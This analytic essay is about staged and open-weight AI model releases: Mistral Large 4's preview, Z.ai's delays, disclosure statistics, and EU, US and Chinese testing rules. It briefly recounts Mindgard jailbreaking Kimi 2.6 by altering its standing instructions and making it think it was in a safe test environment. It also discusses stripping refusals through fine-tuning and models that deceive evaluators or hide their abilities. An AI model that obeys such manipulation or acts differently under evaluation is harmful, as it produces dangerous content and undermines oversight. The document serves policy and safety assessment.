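Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages that differ in the kind of access they give. A model might first be hosted for a small group, then become generally available under monitoring, and eventually have its weights published. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate stage. Thinking Machines acknowledges that hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than plain hosted access, but the provider can still monitor the training, keep its guardrails and close accounts.

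The first three columns below follow the company's proposal. The last gives what would remain unknown at each stage.

| Access | Recipients | What they can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted answers | Vetted defenders | Find weaknesses, patch systems and anticipate misuse | What attackers would ask |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Train the model to detect or block attacks | What an attacker's private data would add |
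| The model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and how capable the model could become | How many people would take the trouble to misuse it |
| Monitored hosted access | The public | Use the model normally, while the provider studies patterns of misuse | What people do when nobody is watching |
| Open weights | Everyone | Run and change the model privately | Most private use, apart from what outsiders discover and report |

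Parts of this approach have precedents. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Early access for defenders resembles responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately so that a patch is ready before the flaw becomes public.

The company sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that stage. The recommendation is still sensible, because a provider learns more about open release by letting vetted people alter a model than by only letting them chat with it.

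These stages do not have to end in publication. Thinking Machines wants each step to depend on the evidence, but it also wants the steps to be quick enough that what defenders learn is still relevant, and these aims can conflict. If vetted researchers need four months to find out how capable an attacker could make a model, and a rival publishes an equally capable model after two, the developer will be tempted to skip the rest of the study.

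DeepSeek's policy also includes staged release, but only as something to consider for models at its middle risk level. Mistral has tried a version of staged release with a large recent model.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own API on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral would monitor access and automatically block malicious requests, particularly those about hacking. Selected security companies and state authorities would get a separate private API to test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly. Their version had fewer safety restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

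Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than planned and 23 days after the preview opened.

The published model differs from the one in the original preview. Mistral says it used feedback from the preview and continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks. The table combines Mistral's figures with the preview's Cyber Index score from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

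| Measure | Preview | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks carried out in a computer terminal | 28% | 41% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws | 50% | 51% |
| Harmful hacking requests refused | 95% | 97% |

It is hard to say how much of this improvement the preview caused. UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 for cybersecurity* reports that Mistral refined the model after testing with governments and corporate users. But Journal du Net had reported on the first day that training was still under way and that the open version should score better, so much of the improvement would probably have happened without a preview.

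The published version refused 96.6% of harmful requests, so the share that got through fell from about 5% to 3.4%. This is a modest gain for people who use the model as supplied, but it makes no difference to an attacker who removes the refusals.

Mistral also says that it adjusted its safeguards because the model might help with real attacks, and *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that it bases these adjustments on data from live monitoring. The article also reports Mistral's warning that companies running their own copies must supply their own guardrails. If Mistral applied the lessons of the preview to its server filters, those filters protect only its API customers.

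Continuing to train the model during the preview also weakened the safety evidence. Mistral's partners could test the October preview thoroughly and still not know what the final version could do. The 13-point rise on Terminal-Bench matters because poor handling of tools and long tasks was one of the things that had held gpt-oss back in hacking exercises. The Cyber Index rose by only one point, which is reassuring, but it does not measure whether a model can carry out a complete attack. Mistral would have learned more about the release by freezing the weights a week or two before publication and asking its partners to repeat their most important tests.

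Announcing the publication date on the first day was another weakness. ITPro reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, so Mistral could in principle have held them back. But the company had promised customers a model within three weeks, and a bad test result in the third week would have been embarrassing and inconvenient. Attackers also knew from the announcement how long they would have to wait for the weights.

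Mistral trained a variant of Large 4 for advanced security work, including simulated attacks, and offers it only to vetted partners under contract. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) reports that these partners may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to attack. The first European partner is Orange Cyberdefense, which will introduce the variant gradually, at first only in some services, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model*.

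Publishing the general model while reserving the specialised variant for Mistral's partners is a reasonable compromise, but how much protection it gives depends on how hard the extra training is to reproduce. The public licence allows people to train the model further. If a skilled group could reproduce most of the private variant's abilities using ordinary hacking exercises, Mistral's contracts would restrain few people besides its partners. The hardware requirements would stop some people, since news.at reports that all the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics chips.

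### What a hosted preview cannot show about modified copies

During a preview, the provider sees requests to a model with its safeguards in place. It can count how many people ask for help with an attack, but when a filter blocks a request, the provider doesn't learn whether the model could have helped. Mistral's less restricted private API was useful because its testers could see more of what the model would do.

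The people using a preview are also a poor sample of those who will use the weights. A criminal who expects monitoring has good reason to avoid the preview, especially if he knows he can soon run the model at home. If the developer finds no serious attack among a million preview users, it has learned much less about the small group waiting for the download than about those users.

Users of an ordinary hosted service cannot remove the model's refusals, merge it with another model, compress it or give it thousands of hours of practice at breaking into systems. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which standard tests often failed to reveal the damage. A hospital's modified copy could therefore behave badly even if the hosted original had performed well for months.

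Hosted fine-tuning closes part of the gap, because the provider can test the altered models its customers make. But the provider sees only the data people are willing to upload. Someone with stolen laboratory protocols or a private collection of software flaws will probably prefer to train on their own machines.

Previews are therefore good at exposing accidents and common misuse, but they give a poor estimate of the worst case. A developer that uses a preview as the last stage before publication should do its own malicious fine-tuning while the preview runs, on the weights it intends to publish, so that outsiders are not the first to test a seriously altered copy.

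Outsiders may help a developer by reporting flaws they find after release. In the summer of 2026, the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its standing instructions and getting it to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment. The altered model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, and helped create an even less restricted assistant. The work took a week. Mindgard told Moonshot about it but had received no reply by the time CBS News reported the case. Moonshot might not have found out otherwise, since anyone can do this with a private copy without the company knowing.

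### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

A public argument began in July 2026 over whether outside discoveries like Mindgard's make open weights safer overall. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the letter accepts that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that they let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers' abilities to detect and simulate attacks.

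Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that he disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make the work harder.

Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in their arguments. NVIDIA sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. This is a reason to examine their claims more carefully, but it doesn't make the claims wrong.

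The letter is right that open weights help people discover problems. Researchers learned much of what they know about how easily refusals can be removed by studying such weights. The letter's argument that open weights also help remedy problems is weaker. Moonshot can correct its next model after reading Mindgard's findings, but people who like the unrestricted Kimi will keep it.

The argument about defence is stronger. Hugging Face's experience after the break-in supports it, because restrictions on closed models blocked the company's investigation. A vetted hosted service with fewer restrictions would have solved that problem, but vetting favours large and well-known organisations. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that customers complained of having little or no access to closed models for defence. A small hospital's security team may never be accepted as a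 trusted partner, but it can download an open-weight model without asking permission.

Attackers can download the model too, and they can benefit from it sooner. An attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. If defenders have the model first, they may gain more from it overall. If everyone gets it on the same day, Amodei's pessimism seems more plausible, at least until the patches are installed.

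The signatories and Anthropic could therefore agree on a temporary delay without agreeing on the long-term value of open weights. According to CBS News, the letter opposes prohibition, and giving defenders a month's head start before publishing a model is not a prohibition.

### Tiers, vetted downloads and the cost of waiting

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a more permanent arrangement in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain fully open. If a frontier model crosses a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could restrict downloads to researchers whose credentials it has checked. Özcan and colleagues compare this with dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive genetic and health data.

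The comparison is useful for deciding who should qualify, but a vetted download is much less secure than a vetted account. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A single leak is enough to make the weights public. If a developer approves 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, through malice or a stolen laptop, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%.

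Sandboxes, the other option that Özcan and colleagues suggest, avoid this by letting researchers experiment without holding the raw weights. They cost money to run and limit some kinds of research, but the developer can close them, which makes them the better choice for a model that is too dangerous to publish.

Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, a serious drawback because most of the world would be left without them. Mistral's customers worry about depending on foreign suppliers, and with some reason, since the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to the Russian article on Mistral's release. Open weights reduce this risk because nobody can cut off a model that is already on a customer's own machines.

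A short delay is a much smaller loss than a permanent restriction. If a model leads its class for six months, a three-week preview takes up about 12% of that time. Many customers can use the hosted version during the preview, so the delay mainly affects people who need their own copy.

Delaying a model's release is less harmful but also less useful when good alternatives are available. With Mistral Large 4, the public probably lost little from the delay. Tom's Hardware counted at least five Chinese open-weight models that scored higher than the Large 4 preview on Artificial Analysis's general index. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro also beat it on the Cyber Index, by 56 to 50. Defenders could use these models during the wait, but attackers could too, so postponing Large 4 protected few people.

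The balance changes for a model that is well ahead of everything else people can download. Delaying its release deprives researchers and defenders of capabilities they can't get elsewhere, but releasing it gives attackers those same new capabilities. Competition also adds pressure to release, because a developer that delays a leading model can't assume that others will wait. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open R1 did better on combined general benchmarks, though those benchmarks do not measure danger.

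Delaying the release of a model's weights helps most if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Before the delay begins, the developer should agree with them on which flaws they will look for and who will patch them, and it should check their progress before publishing. If fifty software companies repaired serious flaws during a three-week delay, that could prevent real harm. The companies get no head start if they first hear about the model when the weights are published.

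## Judging whether a developer did the testing

Most organisations that download a model took no part in its preview and know nobody at the developer. They have to judge the testing from the documents released with the weights, usually a model card and sometimes a technical report. These documents often mix test results with advertising, and even a long one can omit the results that matter most for open weights.

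### Reading a release document

A reader can look for six things. The wording in this table is invented.

| What to look for | An informative answer | An uninformative answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | "The model found 30% of the errors in 50 laboratory protocols" | "The model went through rigorous safety evaluations" |
| Which checkpoint it tested | "We tested the files you can download, and their checksums are below" | "We tested the model family throughout development" |
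| Which safeguards it removed | "We removed the refusals and trained the model further in hacking" | "We tested the model through our API" |
| What bar it applied | "We would have withheld the weights at 20% within ten attempts, a level we set in March" | "We judged the risk acceptable" |
| Who did the testing | "An outside laboratory had the weights for four weeks and is publishing its own report" | "We consulted leading experts" |
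| When they did it | "Testing ended on 3 May, and we published the weights on 20 May" | A report dated a month after the release, with no dates for the tests |

(A checksum is a short code computed from a file. If somebody changes the file, the code no longer matches.)

Claims about safeguards are easy to misread because companies often describe their weights and their hosted service in the same document. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* says DeepSeek's technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says that a "risk control system" solves the problem. If that system runs on DeepSeek's servers, someone who downloads the weights gets the model with the high jailbreak rate. The hosted version may not be much better, since Lingua Sinica says it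 got accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax through DeepSeek's website in about five minutes. Still, DeepSeek published an unflattering number, which is more useful to a reader than a general assurance.

Which lines matter most depends on the reader. A hospital that wants an assistant for its patients should look mainly for tests of the model as supplied, in the languages its patients speak. Someone worried about biological weapons should look for tests of the model with its refusals removed. A small model that does badly at everything needs much less documentation than one that competes with the best, because its general test scores are fairly good evidence that it can't do much harm.

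### What a developer's silence means

If a model card contains no biology results, the developer may have skipped the tests or run them and kept the results private. Usually only the developer can clarify which. Meta, for example, wrote that it had not tested malicious fine-tuning of Code World Model. Google's model card for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, acknowledges that the safety tests used only English prompts. Readers should be careful not to judge a developer harshly for such admissions, since a developer that says nothing may have left the same gap.

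A missing test result is stronger evidence that a developer skipped the test when most developers who run it publish their results. Suppose half of all developers run a certain test, and 80% of those publish the result. Out of 100 developers, 40 publish a result and 60 don't. Only 10 of those 60 ran the test, so there is an 83% chance that any one of them skipped it. If only 10% of those who run the test publish, 95 developers publish no result, and 45 of them ran the test. The chance that any one of the 95 skipped it is then 53%, barely above the 50% for all developers.

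### The 3.6% figure

Chinese developers appear to publish safety test results rarely. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine large Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the main results. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine models (1.1%) had one available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the other 13, the companies presumably said something about safety that SemiAnalysis did not count as a published result.

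Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about a specific model. The result could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims did not count, so DeepSeek got no credit for saying in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. The researchers also did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

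This last choice lowers the percentage considerably. Suppose one company releases a single model with a full set of tests, and a second releases the same model with the same tests, plus 19 untested smaller or specialised versions. The first scores 100% and the second 5%, although they did the same testing. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages for reasons like this. Its choice has some justification, because a smaller or retrained version can behave differently. But even if each of the 31 results could fairly represent four other models too, they would cover only 155 of the 857 models, or 18%.

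The rule was also generous in one way, because it gave a single toxicity score as much credit as a worst-case study. SemiAnalysis also looked for testing closer to what an open-weight release needs, and found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control.

The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Chinese companies test the open-weight models that people use today. It counts 116 research models, releases from before ChatGPT existed, and models whose weights nobody outside the company has. It also doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they would also lose credit for untested variants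 under the same rule.

For 22 of the 31 models with a published result, the first result came out after launch, so nobody outside the company could have used it to argue against releasing the weights.

In *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, Baptista stresses that the report measured disclosure, not internal testing. Many of the 813 models probably did undergo some tests. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI regulation, says that companies must run "a battery of testing" and submit the results to regulators. The vast majority of that testing concerns content, such as politics and social issues. Regulators may therefore have extensive test results for a model that nobody has tested for giving help with pathogens.

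### Nine developers compared

Even finding a model's documents can take effort. When DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could not find an obvious announcement page. As far as he could tell, DeepSeek had released the benchmark scores to its official group on the messaging service WeChat. Somebody then copied them to Reddit, where moderators deleted the post, and the scores ended up in a table on the forum Hacker News.

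The table below compares what nine developers disclosed on the six questions, for one release each. It does not rank the models by safety.

| Developer, model and date | What the developer or others disclosed | What remains unclear or untested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, weights 5 August 2025 | Biology and cybersecurity scores after malicious fine-tuning, and the outside reviewers' advice | The thresholds OpenAI had set in advance |
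| Google, Gemma 3, weights 12 March 2025 | Tests of harmful output without safety filters; a conclusion that the model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers was low | The scores behind that conclusion, and behaviour in other languages |
| Meta, Code World Model, weights September 2025, report dated 11 May 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity scores beside those of rival models | What an attacker could train it to do, which Meta says it did not test |
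| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano, weights 15 December 2025 | A model card with separate parts on bias, explainability, privacy and safety | Dangerous capabilities, since the safety part mainly describes permitted uses and restrictions |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 4, weights 29 October 2026 | Refusal rates and a cybersecurity score for the published weights | What its outside partners found, and whether they tested the final version |
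| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813, weights 13 August 2026 | General benchmark scores at launch; Concordia AI's assessment 104 days later | What DeepSeek itself tested before release |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max, announced July 2026 | No full set of dangerous-capability tests by 15 September, according to SemiAnalysis | Whether Alibaba ran such tests privately |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted 23 October 2026, weights promised by 4 November | Hacking scores with and without data filtering | Whether the reduction survives retraining |
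| Z.ai, GLM-5.3, announced 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | Hacking scores and a period of testing with outside partners | What the partners found, and what result would have stopped the release |

The entries for OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA concern models from 2025, so they may not reflect what these companies do now. The date on a document can also be later than the tests it describes. Meta's report is dated months after the company released the weights, but that may be the date of a revision, and the tests may be much older.

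OpenAI's entry is the only one with a published worst-case estimate. It may look less reassuring than some of the others because publishing an estimate gives readers more to criticise, such as its margin of error.

Of the nine, the Chinese company Z.ai changed its practice most visibly during 2026. It offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later, with no safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In November Z.ai offered GLM-5.4 as a hosted model and said, according to Willison, that the weights would follow "after completing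 necessary safety hardening".

These delays are an improvement, but outsiders still have little they can check. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the two weeks of evaluation, and that Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability. High scores on those tests are evidence of danger, but they also make the model more attractive to security companies. Z.ai could have made its account much more useful by stating what score would have led it to keep the weights private. The term "safety hardening" could mean anything from a new filter to months of retraining.

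A safety framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, so it does not replace test results. But readers can more easily notice a missing result when they know what the company promised to measure. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. DeepSeek has since published one.

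### What outsiders found in Z.ai's models

When a developer's documents give little detail, outsiders can fill in some of the gaps once the weights are public. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release, and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model from December 2025, and in cybersecurity it was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The developer of such a capable model should have expected outsiders to ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests.

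CAISI also measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, while noting that people who host the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, including whether it refused harmful requests. The Next Web reported the result under a headline that open-weight AI had caught up on capability but not on safety. SaferAI used a hosted version of the model, so a refusal could have come from the model's training or from something the host added, and the test doesn't show which. If the hosted version helped with a dangerous request, the downloaded model probably would too, since it has no additional filters.

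SaferAI's tests are more useful to a company deciding whether to offer the model to customers than to someone estimating the worst case.

The outside evidence on GLM-5.3 came from a competitor, Anthropic, whose security researchers gave the model 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal test. In a passage quoted by Willison, they report that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that Anthropic considered GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

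Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its test is private, so nobody else can repeat it. The gap between the two leading models could also easily be chance, since with one trial per task it would be four successes against six. But Z.ai had itself warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking. Since the developer and its competitor agree on this, it is probably true.

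Anthropic's report appeared at the end of September, about a month after Z.ai published the weights, so it came too late to influence the release.

### What the law requires

Some governments now require developers to test certain models or to disclose what they tested.

| Rule | Status | Duty before or at release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Evaluate models with "systemic risk", including by attacking them, and reduce the risks | The European Commission's AI Office, with powers to fine since 2 August 2026 |
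| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the Act | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and tests | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Publish a report on each new frontier model; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
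| China's interim measures on generative AI | Binding since 15 August 2023 | Assess the security of public services that could influence opinion, and file details with the authorities | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | No mandatory duty linked to a model's capability | No regulator |

#### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models but does not set a date. Recital 114, which explains the article's purpose, says the evaluation should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market. Offering weights for download counts as putting the model on the market, and the duty applies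 to foreign developers too.

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation that other developers keep for regulators and for companies building on the model. The exemption doesn't remove the duty to test, and developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they lose the exemption and have the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

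The Commission's guidelines also interpret "open-source" narrowly, excluding any licence that restricts who may use a model or makes some users pay. Willison notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that host models for others to reach a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Kimi K3 therefore probably would not qualify as open-source, although anyone can download it.

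The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would achieve little once a model's weights have been released openly, so the AI Office has to act before the release.

The Code of Practice describes in more detail how to comply. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four kinds of risk that DeepSeek later chose for its own policy. Signatories must try to elicit at least as much capability from a model as a realistic attacker could. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A signatory that publishes weights would find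 it hard to satisfy these provisions without a test like malicious fine-tuning.

The signatory normally has to send its report to the AI Office by the day of release. It can ask for up to 15 more working days if it submits an interim report. That extension is reasonable for a hosted model, but with open weights the regulator might not read the full report until three weeks after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

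The public gets at most a summary of the developer's report. If a European reader finds no results for a model, the AI Office may still have the full report.

#### California and New York

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also report the results of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Release includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition would not cover the risk that a model generates images of child abuse.

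The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives readers somewhat more reason to believe a covered developer that claims to have run a test. But it doesn't require a model to reach any particular result, and nobody has to approve the tests before the release. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their reports, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

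New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach. The main practical difference is that New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The federal government relies on voluntary review. According to The Next Web, the White House's framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed models and reportedly does not yet include open ones. This omission is strange because review before release is more valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw.

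#### Models below the thresholds

Both states apply their laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A common estimate of pretraining operations is six times the number of parameters used for each word fragment, times the number of fragments in the training data. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each fragment, so its pretraining would reach the European threshold at about 42 trillion fragments and the states' threshold at about 417 trillion. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Later training adds more operations, but GLM-5.2 could plausibly be below the European threshold and is probably far below the states' threshold, even though CAISI considered it the strongest open-weight model of its time.

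The same may be true of gpt-oss-120b. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format developers commonly use for training. Even at that speed, the model's 2.1 million chip-hours of training would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The exact total is uncertain because other work, such as generating training data with a larger model, might also count. But OpenAI's worst-case study was probably more than any of these laws would have required.

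Most people who modify a model don't have these duties either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at the rent assumed earlier. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. The original developer is therefore the only party regulators are likely to ask about the altered copies.

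#### China

China's binding rules mainly govern services. Sheehan says that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators set up the approval system. The approvals were essentially licences then but have since become more like registration.

Under TC260-003, a 2024 document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These thresholds are clearer than those in most Western model cards, and a model can fail by being too cautious as well as by giving harmful answers. But the tests mostly cover the content of answers, so a model could pass easily while being very good at hacking. A national standard based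 on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Such standards are formally voluntary, but companies have good reason to follow one when they file with the regulator.

The same committee prepared the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026. Arab48 reports that the framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain resources without permission. These dangers are much closer to the ones Western developers test for, but the framework does not require testing for them.

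Developers can also submit products for evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists several tests, including ones for coding models, smartphones and development platforms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a reader who sees that a model passed an *anquan* test needs to check whether the test covered dangerous knowledge, political content or ordinary computer security.

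The interim measures do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so uploading weights to a foreign site does not by itself trigger the required assessment. Many Chinese developers also run public chatbots and have to test those, but they may test them with the service's filters on. The results would then be weak evidence of how the downloadable model behaves without those filters.
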